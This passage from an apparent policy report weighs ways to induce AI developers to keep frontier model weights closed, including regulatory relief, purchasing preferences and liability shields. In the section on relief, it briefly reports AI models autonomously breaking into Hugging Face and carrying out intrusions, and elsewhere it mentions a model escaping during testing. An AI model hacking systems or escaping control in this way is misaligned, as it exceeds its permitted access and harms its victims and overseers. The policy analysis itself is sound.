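α₀ is the model's performance at release, and α₁ is its performance after fine-tuning. δ is the share of revenue the developer keeps if it stays closed, ε is the reputation it gains from openness, and c is the cost of running the model for customers. If p is below this value, the developer stays closed and accepts the burden.

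The paper illustrates the curve with ε = 0.15 and c = 0.01. Suppose also that the developer would keep half the revenue, the threshold is 0.5 and fine-tuning adds almost nothing, so α₀ and α₁ are equal. The burden then has to reach 0.67 before the developer opens a model with a performance of 1, and 3.35 for a model with a performance of 5. A fixed amount of paperwork can sway the developer of a weak model, while the developer of a strong one will do the paperwork and keep selling access. Qiu and colleagues point out that the rule then leaves both companies worse off without making the model more open. If the burden and the threshold are both too high, the developer doesn't release the model at all.

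This suggests that the European exemption would change few decisions at the frontier even if it applied there. Relief for closure might also have little effect. Meta does publish strong models, so it presumably sees gains from openness, such as pressure on competitors' prices, that the equation represents only as reputation. If those gains also grow with the quality of the model, relief worth a fixed sum will do least to persuade developers to close the models that matter most. However, the theory includes only one developer and assumes that openness is generally good, so it can't show when incentives for closure are worthwhile.

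### Four kinds of relief for closed models

**Faster review.** The agencies that run the federal review could promise developers of closed models an answer in 10 days instead of 30. If a new model earned $3 million a day, saving 20 days would be worth up to $60 million to its developer. But developers can legally skip the review, so the promise is valuable only to the extent that skipping is risky. And as long as open models are exempt, releasing a model openly would still be faster. A shorter review would also give the government less time to test models, and organisations with early access less time to fix the software flaws that a new cyber model can find. Guaranteeing a review of at most 30 days would be safer, though companies would value it less.

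The government could reward developers that keep their weights closed with lighter reporting duties, though most of the binding American duties come from the states. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which passed the legislature in 2026. All three require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. A president cannot waive these duties, but the state legislatures can change them and Congress can override them. Lighter duties would save a developer staff time and some legal risk, since fines run up to one million dollars per violation in California and three million for repeat violations under the other two laws. Those savings are small for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model. The public would lose more, because outside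 researchers can't examine the inner workings of a closed model, so officials depend heavily on what its developer reports.

**Protection from differing state laws.** Congress could override state AI laws, which a company that dislikes following several sets of rules might value highly. But Congress has been reluctant to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Trump administration has tried to weaken the state laws without Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge them in court and raised the possibility of restricting federal funds to states with "onerous" ones. The privacy group EPIC has contested each of these moves, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's view that neither a president nor an agency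 can cancel a state's law.

A narrower version now under discussion is the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. For three years, it would block state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. It would instead give the largest developers federal duties, including undergoing an independent audit every six months and reporting serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls this the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thinks the draft as written would do more harm than good because it overrides too much state law. After the November elections, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state laws to continue but saw a chance of a federal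 standard.

The draft would protect open and closed developers alike, so it gives no developer a reason to withhold weights. Congress could create that incentive by protecting only companies that keep covered weights closed. Oddly, Californians would then lose their state's safeguards only against developers that don't publish their models. The draft also leaves states free to regulate how companies distribute AI models, so a state could perhaps still restrict the publication of weights. That would put some pressure on open developers even without a federal incentive.

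A company that builds its own data centres may care more about quicker permits than about relief from any of these rules. Opening a large site several months early could be worth more than years of lighter reporting. The federal government controls permits on its own land and some environmental reviews, but local authorities usually decide on zoning, and utilities must connect the site to the grid. A startup that rents its computing would gain nothing directly. Quicker permits could limit neighbours' chance to object to noise, water use or new power lines, but they would not weaken supervision of the AI itself.

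Faster permits would be hard to use as a reward for keeping weights closed, because the administration already wants to speed up data centre construction for everyone. To favour closed developers, it would have to process other companies' applications more slowly than it could, which comes close to penalising them for publishing their weights.

### What happened when regulators inspected less

Regulators in other fields have traded lighter supervision for better conduct. The US Environmental Protection Agency did so with Performance Track, a voluntary programme that ran from 2000 to 2009 and attracted hundreds of factories and other facilities. Facilities could join if they had a good record of obeying environmental law, had a system for managing their effects on the environment, and set themselves targets that went beyond the law. In return, the agency publicly recognised them, gave them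 low priority for routine inspections, and relaxed some reporting and waste-storage rules.

In 2007, the agency's inspector general examined a sample of 30 members and found that only two had met all their targets. Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash studied the programme for about a decade, using surveys and interviews. In *Performance Track's Postmortem* (2014), they reported no sound evidence for the agency's claim that the programme had attracted the best environmental performers. Members differed from similar facilities outside the programme mainly in how keen they were to deal with government and community groups.

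The same agency's Audit Policy worked better. It reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that regulators went on to inspect these companies less often and that the companies' compliance and environmental performance improved. It concluded that the leniency was justified. To get any relief, companies had to give the regulator specific, useful information by admitting a violation.

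A promise to keep weights closed is easier to check than a promise to become greener, because anyone can see whether a company has put a model up for download. An AI programme might therefore avoid Performance Track's trouble with checking promises. But like Performance Track, it would attract companies that already do what it asks. Anthropic, for example, could join on the first day without changing its plans. Keeping weights closed also does not show that a developer tests its models carefully or reports accidents, so it is a poor reason to inspect that developer less.

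### Relief where the danger is greatest

The offer is meant for the most dangerous models, so any relief would loosen supervision where it matters most. A model with closed weights can still do damage while its developer runs it, even though strangers can't alter it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were closed, and Hugging Face found that they carried out 17,600 hacking actions in five days, according to Mitchell. Forlini reports that Anthropic later confirmed three intrusions by its own models. A government that had given up incident reports in exchange for closed weights might have learned of such cases late or not at all.

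Supporters of relief can reply that it need only cover duplicate work. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine American and international frameworks for frontier AI. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish it in some form, and assess and reduce their models' risks. One document could satisfy most of them. Incident reports could work the same way. New York's deadline for a report is 72 hours. California and the federal draft both set a deadline of 15 days, or 24 hours in the most urgent cases. If both states accepted a single report filed by the earlier deadline, the company would file once instead of twice, and neither state would learn of an incident later than it does now.

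The regimes overlap only partly. Illinois's bill requires outside audits, while California and New York only ask developers to disclose whether they used one. The European rules cover risks, such as large-scale manipulation, that the American bills leave out. A government that accepted compliance with the lightest regime as sufficient for all of them would lose the audits and the coverage of those additional risks.

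Even if officials drew the line carefully, the relief would be small. If duplicate filings cost Tarn $3 million a year, it would not give up a release worth $150 million to avoid them. The government would probably have to cut into testing, audits or incident reports to change Tarn's decision through regulatory relief alone, and those are the duties it most needs from a company with a dangerous model. Removing true duplicates also makes sense for every developer, so limiting that relief to closed developers would waste open developers' time for very little leverage.

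Ending the exemption for open weights would be a better first step. Reviewing open and closed frontier models on the same terms would remove a reward for publishing weights without weakening supervision of closed models. Officials would also see a dangerous open model before its weights were public, while the developer could still withhold them. Under the present order, officials could ask the developer to do so but could not require it.

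## Preference in government purchasing

A purchasing preference gives a company a better chance of selling to the government if it promises not to publish certain weights. The government would pay higher prices or have fewer suppliers to choose from, but it would not have to supervise dangerous models less closely, as it might under regulatory relief. Federal agencies already attach conditions to the AI they buy, but the main conditions do not require developers to keep weights closed, and some favour open models.

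### Five ways to favour a supplier

An agency buying AI typically describes what it needs, invites offers, rejects unqualified bidders, scores the rest and signs a contract with the winner. A promise not to publish weights could count at any of these steps.

Under an eligibility rule, the agency considers only bidders that have promised to keep their weights closed. Tarn would have to certify in its bid that it would not publish the weights of specified models for, say, three years. This puts the most pressure on bidders, but it could exclude the best product. The European Commission has proposed an eligibility rule for a different purpose. Its Cloud and AI Development Act would set "sovereignty" requirements for companies that sell cloud services to public bodies, according to the law blog Inside Government Contracts.

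An agency could instead award points for the promise. Suppose it gives up to 90 points for quality and price and 10 for promising to keep weights closed. Tarn earns 80 of the 90 and a competitor earns 84. If only Tarn makes the promise, it wins by 90 to 84. Bidders would need to know about the points in advance. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget director's memo on AI purchases, lets agencies use companies' disclosures to compare offers, but only if the invitation to bid lists the relevant factors.

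With a price preference, the agency adds a percentage to some bids before comparing them. Suppose Tarn makes the promise and bids $1.08 billion, while a competitor that wants to stay free to publish bids $1 billion. With a 10% preference, the agency treats the competitor's bid as $1.1 billion, so Tarn wins and the government pays $80 million more than the competitor bid. American agencies already add 10% to competing bids in some purchases to help small businesses in designated poorer areas.

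Agencies can also reserve some contracts for certain kinds of company, as the US government does for small businesses. The government could reserve one large AI contract for developers that keep their most capable weights closed and leave its other AI contracts open to all developers. This would limit agencies' choice of supplier less than a general eligibility rule would.

In an advance purchase commitment, the government promises to buy something later if the seller meets its conditions. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation made a $1.5 billion commitment of this kind for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. A government could promise Tarn $200 million of business a year for three years, starting on the day Tarn would have published its weights. This form suits the purpose best because officials can time it to the release decision. With the other four, Tarn may have to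 decide long before any agency is ready to buy.

### Conditions that agencies already attach

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for use across the federal government, spent much of 2026 rewriting a single clause on AI. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required contractors to use only American AI, with no foreign components. It would have made a contractor responsible for any outside company whose AI it used, even if that company had not signed anything. It would also have stopped AI systems from refusing government work because of the developer's policies.

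Companies objected, and GSA softened the draft in June. Under the revision, described in Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), contractors only had to "maximize" their use of models from American companies free of foreign control. They could include foreign open-source components that brought no security risk or foreign control, and they did not have to disclose model weights.

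Developers of open models still had a problem, because the draft would have made contractors pass some of their obligations on to the model's developer. The publisher of a free model may have no dealings with the government and never see its data. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Nvidia argued the draft would shut such publishers out of government work.

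GSA's final AI contract clause took effect on 19 October. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contractors no longer have to pass the foreign-control requirements on to the developer of a "fully open" model. Under the definition given in Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the developer must make the model's architecture, weights, code and training data available for public inspection. A developer that publishes only the weights does not get the exception.

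This has more to do with foreign control than with what strangers might do with a model, though it might look like a small penalty for publishing weights. A developer could gain the exception by publishing its code and data as well, whereas a preference for closure would reward publishing less. The useful precedent is GSA's workable definition of an open-weight model in a standard contract, which a no-release condition could borrow.

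The budget office memo, from December 2025, implements President Trump's order that agencies buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Agencies must ask vendors for documents such as a usage policy and a summary of the model's training, risks and test results. They do not have to apply these requirements to models they obtain under a free, open-source licence, although Vought tells them to check such models before use. Federal purchasing rules, like the federal review of frontier models, have therefore been lighter for some open models than for closed ones. The advantage is small, because most developers already produce the basic documents. Muse Spark Open's licence may also be too restrictive to qualify for the exemption.

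The memo also shows how agencies can enforce a purchasing condition. Vought tells them to label the relevant terms as material to eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) adds that a vendor in breach might face exclusion from future contracts or a claim under the False Claims Act, which penalises false statements made to obtain government money. But Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for giving existing contracts little scrutiny. A promise not to publish model weights would be easier to check than a promise of neutrality.

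The memo does not bind national security systems, but in October the Pentagon issued its own guidance on buying AI that meets the two principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

The White House's main purchasing directive for defence and intelligence, *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, supports the use of open models. Signed by Trump in June 2026, it tells agencies to adapt "commercial or open-source AI technologies" from diverse suppliers, large and small. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that they should quickly adopt the most advanced models from multiple vendors. A summary on Mondaq notes that the defence and intelligence agencies had 120 days to update their purchasing processes. A preference for closed models would have to fit with these instructions, or the president would have to change them.

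### Which models and companies the promise would bind

A promise limited to the model an agency buys would achieve little. Tarn could sell the government one version and publish a nearly identical one under another name, or publish a stronger model that no agency had ordered.

The promise should therefore cover all of Tarn's models above the danger line, whether or not the government buys them. Tarn could still publish weaker models, and even sell them to agencies. A wider promise benefits the public more, but it also requires Tarn to give up more, possibly several releases to win one contract.

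The contract also needs to cover Tarn's affiliates. Otherwise Tarn could transfer the weights to a subsidiary or sister company and let it publish them. The contract could bind every company that Tarn controls or that controls Tarn, along with anyone who receives the weights from Tarn or those companies.

The company that signs the contract often did not develop the model. Vought notes that agencies commonly buy through resellers or as part of another company's larger product. A reseller can't promise that Tarn will keep its weights closed unless Tarn agrees. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that GSA's June draft addressed a similar gap by requiring the contractor to pass the terms down to its suppliers or obtain signed statements that they were complying. An agency could likewise require a statement from Tarn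 before buying its model from another company.

Companies may resist applying a no-release condition to a model's developer. In its comments on the June draft, Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," and GSA's final clause limited most obligations to subcontractors that handle government data. A no-release condition is unrelated to government data and has to apply to the developer, because only the developer can decide to publish the model.

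### What a preference is worth to a company

Suppose Tarn is competing for a $1 billion contract. The promise would raise its chance of winning by 20 percentage points, and Tarn would keep 30% of the price as profit if it won. These figures are invented.

expected gain = 0.20 × $1 billion × 0.30 = $60 million

The $60 million is well short of the $150 million Tarn would gain by publishing its weights, although it would be enough for Cairn, which stood to gain only $50 million. To match $150 million, the promise would have to raise Tarn's chance of winning the contract by 50 percentage points, or the contract would have to be worth $2.5 billion. The $60 million may also be too high, because if Tarn is short of computing capacity, it would have to turn away other customers to serve the government, and the profit lost from them should be subtracted.

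A 10% price preference on this contract could cost the government up to $100 million, if Tarn wins with a bid almost 10% above a competitor's $1 billion bid. But the government pays extra only when the preference changes the winner. If the chance of that is 20%, the expected cost is at most $20 million, a third of what Tarn expects to gain. Most of Tarn's gain comes from the competitor that loses the contract.

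This assumes that Tarn bids the same amount with or without the preference. It might instead bid higher, knowing that the agency will mark up its competitor's bid. The government would then pay more even when Tarn would have won without the preference. A higher bid would also reduce Tarn's advantage, and a 10% increase would cancel a 10% preference.

A preference also loses value when many companies qualify for it. Most leading American developers already keep their best models closed and could easily promise to continue. The preference would then give them an advantage over Tarn but not over each other. The government would waste less on these developers than it would with cash payments, and Tarn would still have a reason to make the promise too.

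That reason would partly be fear of losing business Tarn might otherwise have won. An inducement is supposed to leave a company that declines it no worse off than before. A preference on existing contracts doesn't do this, because declining would lower Tarn's chances of winning them. An advance commitment to buy something extra comes closer, since Tarn could refuse it and still compete for everything else on the old terms.

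### Federal AI spending beside company revenues

Federal contract records don't directly show total AI spending because many models are bought as part of other products. Larson, Denford and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government*, estimated it from individual contracts. The potential value of federal AI contracts rose from $355 million to about $4.6 billion in the year to August 2023, and the Defense Department accounted for almost all of the increase. Potential value includes options that agencies may never use, so actual spending was lower.

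Contracts with individual frontier developers have been much smaller. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue at more than $20 billion in 2025, and Meta reported about $201 billion for the year, mostly from advertising. Even if the Pentagon spent the full $200 million in one year, that would equal about 1% of OpenAI's revenue or 0.1% of Meta's. Both government spending and AI revenues have probably grown since, but spending would have to grow many times over to become a significant share of Meta's revenue.

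This is a serious weakness, because Meta is the clearest example of an American company with a frontier release to give up. The $60 million in the example would be about 0.03% of Meta's 2025 revenue. A smaller open developer might respond more strongly, since the survival of a startup earning $50 million a year could depend on a $100 million contract. But such a company is also less likely to have a model above the danger line.

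AI companies seem to value government customers for more than immediate profit, so a purchasing preference could be worth more to them than the profit it brings right away. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their products for a dollar for the first year, and Google charged 47 cents per agency. They may have hoped to sell at full price later, or to reassure banks and hospitals that their products were safe to buy. These discounts don't necessarily mean that the companies value the government market more than a major release.

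Companies can also stop bidding if the terms are too demanding. During the dispute over GSA's clause, some warned that they might sell to the government through other channels, and Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that even after the October revision, the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, thought parts of the clause "could hamper technology companies from participating". If Meta stopped bidding, agencies would have fewer models to choose from and Meta would still be free to publish its weights.

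### Agencies that want to run their own models

CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* (2024) gives several practical reasons for the Pentagon to want open models. Staff can run an open model on military machines without first certifying its developer, and any qualified contractor can retrain it as conditions change. Open models also give the Pentagon more suppliers and a stronger position when negotiating with vendors of closed models.

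Defence buyers will pay heavily for this kind of independence. When the Army chose a new assault aircraft, it turned down a bid $3.6 billion lower, according to CSIS, and picked a supplier that offered full access to the technical data needed for maintenance. With AI, independence also means that the supplier can't switch the system off. The June memorandum bars vendors from disabling systems the military depends on, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. An agency that holds its own copy of the weights doesn't have to rely on such a rule.

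Part of the objection no longer applies if the condition covers what the developer publishes rather than what the agency buys. An agency could continue using Muse Spark Open, or any other model already available for download, while Meta promised to keep a later, more dangerous model closed.

The government could buy licensed copies of the most capable models. Tarn would deliver the weights to a government data centre without publishing them. Officials could then run the model offline and keep the same version for years. They could also fine-tune it on classified data if the licence allowed. Google already sells a version of its closed Gemini models that customers can run on their own premises without an internet connection.

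Such copies would meet most of the agencies' needs. However, CSIS doubted that closed developers would hand over weights for other companies to modify, so the agency might still depend on Tarn for repairs and retraining. It could make access for outside contractors a condition of the preference, although Tarn would ask for more in return. Independent researchers could not examine the model as they can a published one. A licence can also expire, so the agency should insist on the right to keep running its copy. Each additional copy also creates another place from which the weights could be stolen, so this solution suits a few secure facilities better than every federal office.

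### Keeping room for smaller suppliers

A preference for closed weights could favour large companies, since few others can train a frontier model and serve it to millions of people. Government buying already favours them in some programmes. GSA's OneGov initiative negotiates government-wide discounts directly with technology companies, and it did not sign its first direct contract with a small business until October 2026, according to *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026).

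Agencies could also become tied to whichever closed model they chose first. The July open letter in support of open weights, which had more than 230 signatories by August, warned that customers of a single provider can lose the knowledge and capabilities they have built up. The signatories also rejected the idea that a model is safe just because it is closed.

Contract terms can make changing suppliers easier. GSA's March draft would have required open data formats and tools for exporting an agency's documents and conversations to another system. But an agency that has fine-tuned Tarn's model can't move the result to a competitor's model, so it would have to pay for fine-tuning again if it switched. The government could reduce this risk by splitting a large purchase between two suppliers, though it would lose some of its volume discount.

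A narrow condition would also help small companies. A firm that builds software on other developers' models has no frontier weights to publish, so it could qualify automatically. Requiring every bidder to prove that its products contain no open model would exclude many small firms without preventing any dangerous releases.

### Whether purchasing conditions change wider conduct

Under a no-release condition, a company would have to change what it does worldwide to sell to one customer. Some of the best evidence that such conditions can work comes from employment rules. From 1965 until Trump revoked the rule in January 2025, larger federal contractors had to take active steps to recruit minority workers and, from 1967, women. The duty normally covered all of a company's workplaces, including those that did no government work.

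Workplaces came under this duty, and left it, at different times, so Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, could follow the same workplace before and after the change and compare it with others whose status had not changed. Five years after a workplace first came under the duty, the black share of its employees had risen by an average of 0.8 percentage points, and the share kept growing at a similar pace after the duty ended. Miller attributes this partly to employers having found better ways to screen applicants. Companies choose whether to seek federal contracts, so the comparison is less reliable than a randomized experiment, but it is much stronger evidence than a survey of contractors' opinions.

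The study supports the idea that a purchasing condition can affect a company well beyond the contract. But the change was gradual and modest, and hiring somewhat differently probably cost most employers far less than $150 million. The effect may also not last in Tarn's case. An employer that has learned to recruit better has a reason to continue, whereas Tarn could publish its weights the day after its promise expired. It might keep them closed if by then it had built a profitable business selling access to the model, and an advance purchase commitment lasting several years would give it time to build one.

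## Protection from liability

A government could promise a company some protection against lawsuits over its AI models if the company keeps their weights closed. This would cost the treasury little, and a large company might value it more than preference in government purchasing. But people harmed by the models would bear much of the loss, and the company would have less reason to make its closed models safe. American lawmakers have proposed several liability shields for AI developers since 2025, but none requires developers to keep their weights closed.

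### How a developer can be liable today

Suppose a criminal uses Tarn's model to write a computer worm that does $50 million of damage to hospitals. The criminal probably can't pay, so the hospitals sue Tarn. Their claim falls under tort law, the mostly judge-made state law that lets people seek compensation from those who wrongfully harm them.

Everyone has a duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage property. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) concludes that this duty already applies to frontier developers. The hospitals would have to show that Tarn was careless and that its carelessness caused the damage. If Tarn had ignored safety practices that its competitors follow, a court would treat that as strong evidence of carelessness.

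Tarn could reply that the criminal did the damage. Courts often accept that defence when nobody could have foreseen the misuse, but AI companies have publicly warned about misuse for years. But judges apply foreseeability flexibly, and states have disagreed about whether gun manufacturers are liable for mass shootings. Van der Merwe and colleagues think states could disagree similarly about AI. In 2024 they found little, if any, case law on developers of general-purpose models.

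Under strict liability, Tarn would have to pay even if it had been careful. Courts apply this rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and they rarely add to the list. They also tend not to apply it to the maker of a dangerous object once the maker no longer controls the object.

### What publishing the weights changes

Publishing the weights probably makes it easier to prove that Tarn was careless. Users can strip the safeguards from a published model, so the hospitals' lawyers could argue that publishing it was itself careless. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and argues that any liability system would in practice amount to strict liability for open-weight models, because their developers could always have kept them closed as a stronger precaution. This may be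 too strong, because the law requires reasonable precautions, which are not always the strongest available, and a jury could decide that the benefits of publishing justified the risk.

On the other hand, publishing the weights makes it harder to prove that the model caused the damage. If the criminal used a closed model, Tarn may have records of the requests and answers, which the hospitals can demand in court. Tarn has no records of how a downloaded copy was used, and the hospitals may never learn that AI was involved. Tarn could also blame whoever fine-tuned the copy, or argue that the criminal would otherwise have used another open model.

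A closed developer's control over its model can also expose it to liability. If Tarn's staff saw someone building a worm and left the account open, the hospitals would have a strong case against the company. If Tarn had published the weights, it couldn't cut anyone off, so the hospitals could blame it only for what it did up to publication.

Keeping the weights closed probably reduces Tarn's overall legal risk, but it is unclear by how much. In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) argues that open models should meet the same legal standards as closed ones, apart from a narrow safe harbour for non-commercial research. Even under identical standards, developers of open and closed models would face different risks.

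### Four kinds of protection

Suppose that, without legal protection, a court would order Tarn to pay $10 billion for harm done with a closed model. If Tarn had immunity, the victims would get nothing from it, though immunity laws usually make exceptions for the worst conduct. If damages were capped at $1 billion, Tarn would pay $1 billion and the victims would lose the other $9 billion unless someone else paid.

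A presumption of reasonable care would make the court assume that Tarn was careful until the victims produced evidence that it wasn't. If they succeeded, Tarn would owe the full $10 billion. Victims normally have to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption may be worth much less to Tarn than immunity.

With government-backed insurance, the victims would still receive the money, but taxpayers would cover part of it. Tarn might pay a premium, and it would benefit by the difference between that premium and what a private insurer would charge.

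### What a cap is worth

Suppose that Tarn, if it keeps its model closed, faces a 1% chance each year of a $10 billion judgment. These figures are invented. A cap of $1 billion would give it expected relief of

0.01 × ($10 billion − $1 billion) = $90 million a year

This assumes that Tarn could pay $10 billion. A company with only $2 billion in assets can't lose more than that, so the cap would save it at most $1 billion, and its expected relief would be $10 million a year.

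| Company's assets | Expected yearly cost without the cap | Expected yearly cost with the cap | Relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion or more | $100 million | $10 million | $90 million |
| $2 billion | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| $500 million | $5 million | $5 million | None |

Protection is worth least to small firms, whereas a government contract may matter more to a startup than to Meta. In this respect a liability cap suits the purpose of the offer better than a contract does, because the companies most able to build a dangerous model are mostly large. Three years of protection would be worth $270 million to Tarn if it had the assets to pay a judgment, more than the $150 million it would gain by publishing its weights. But that value depends on how likely Tarn thinks a judgment is, and it would fall to $27 million if Tarn's lawyers put the chance at 0.1% a year.

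The relief also equals the compensation victims can expect to lose. Alder and Birch would have stayed closed anyway, but if they have the same risk and enough assets to pay, they will take the protection too. Victims would then lose an expected $270 million a year in compensation, and the government would have changed only Tarn's decision.

### Proposals that trade protection for conduct

Ball proposes that a government commission license private organisations to write safety standards, certify developers that meet them, and audit those developers each year. A certified developer would be immune from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models. Ball compares AI to the telephone system, since people defrauded by phone cannot sue the phone company. The developer would lose its immunity if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would remain liable for harm from its own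 use of a model, such as when a model escapes during testing.

Ball would let developers of open models take part in the scheme, possibly under separate standards. If Ball is right that they would otherwise face something close to strict liability, they would gain the most from immunity. A developer that could get certified would then have more reason to publish its weights. The scheme is still a proposal, but a similar idea reached the California legislature.

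**California's SB 813.** The bill was sponsored by Fathom, which hoped to become a certifier and where Ball was a fellow. The first version would have protected anyone sued over injuries or property damage caused by a certified AI model, except for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software, uses it anyway and kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have held either the company or the software's developer liable.

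In April 2025, the bill's author agreed to replace this defence with a presumption of reasonable care that would protect only developers and that victims could overcome with evidence. The presumption also seems to have been dropped later. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes voluntary standards for AI auditors and lists no liability protection. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January. Neither the 2025 version nor the one described in July 2026 made closed weights a condition.

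**The federal RISE Act.** Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which is unrelated to New York's RAISE Act. It would protect a developer from liability when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its product to serve a client and the product makes an error, unless the developer was reckless. To qualify, the developer would have to publish the instructions that shape the model's behaviour and a description of its training, performance and known limits. The developer would also have to update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or finding a serious fault.

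The RISE Act does not mention releasing weights, so open developers could qualify for its protection by publishing the same documents as closed ones. It also gives developers little reason to keep weights closed because it does not protect them from claims over deliberate misuse, which is the main fear about open weights. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* lists the bill as still in committee, and if it does not pass, it will expire with the current Congress in early January.

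Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), most directly concerns the dangers discussed here. It would protect frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm would have to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release and report its test results. It would lose protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

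The protocol would have to explain how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering, but the developer could publish the weights and keep its protection from liability. The developer would have to describe how it monitors a model only if it deploys the model itself, so an open developer might have less to explain. The bill could therefore have reduced a company's legal risk from publishing a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. One of Ball's fallback options would instead protect developers only below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage, and leave them exposed to claims over larger disasters.

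OpenAI supported Illinois's SB 3444 (PPC Land, *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*), but the state senate sent the bill back to the Assignments committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). On 6 July Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires independent safety audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). State agencies will enforce the law, which, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, gives private individuals no new right to sue.

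### Making closure a condition

Lawmakers could turn any of these shields into an incentive by limiting it to developers that keep their dangerous models closed. The protection would have to end if the developer published the weights, at least for harm done afterwards. Otherwise Tarn could be protected for three years, publish the weights, and still be protected when someone misused a downloaded copy.

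A liability shield for firms that promise not to publish their weights needs a separate rule for theft. A firm whose weights were stolen and used in an attack could still say that it had kept its promise. If the shield covered the attack, the firm would have less reason to guard its weights, so the law could withhold protection when poor security contributed to the theft.

Congress would also be better placed than a state to make the offer. Tort law differs between states, so if Illinois shielded Tarn, victims elsewhere might still sue under their own states' laws. The RISE Act avoids this by overriding state claims that fall within its shield.

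### Nuclear power, anti-terrorism products and vaccines

Congress has limited liability for dangerous or essential industries before. In 1957 it passed the Price-Anderson Act because private insurers would not cover the full cost of a nuclear accident. Reactor owners bought up to $60 million of private insurance, the government promised another $500 million, and the Act capped total liability at $560 million.

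Congress later replaced the government's share for large reactors with money from the industry. Owners now carry $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every owner must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. After a serious enough accident, owners also give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

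The SAFETY Act of 2002 encouraged companies to sell anti-terrorism products after the September 11 attacks. The Department of Homeland Security reviews a product and decides how much insurance its seller must carry, and that amount caps the seller's liability after a terrorist attack. The department has approved many hundreds of products and services. The best-known dispute over the Act followed the 2017 mass shooting at a Las Vegas concert. MGM Resorts, which owned the venue, argued that the Act protected it because it had hired an approved security company. MGM and its insurers settled with the victims for $800 million before a court ruled on that argument.

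In the 1980s, lawsuits drove several companies out of the vaccine business. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 required people who believed a vaccine had injured them to apply first to a federal compensation programme, where they do not have to prove the manufacturer was at fault. The programme has awarded more than $5 billion, funded by a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease it prevents. Ball cites estimates that 85% of the money in this system reaches victims, compared with about half in ordinary tort cases.

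Congress protected these companies to increase supply, so the precedents are weak evidence of whether protection would persuade Meta to withhold a model. They are more useful as examples of what the public can get in return for protection. The nuclear and vaccine laws created other ways to pay victims, and federal regulators still inspect reactors and license vaccines. An AI liability shield without a compensation fund would give companies similar protection but leave victims worse off.

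A compensation fund like the one for vaccine injuries would suit closed models fairly well, because their developers could add a small charge to each request. Nobody can collect that charge from people running downloaded copies. But those injuries happen regularly enough for officials to estimate the yearly cost, whereas a single major AI disaster might empty the fund.

### Whether protection makes closed models less safe

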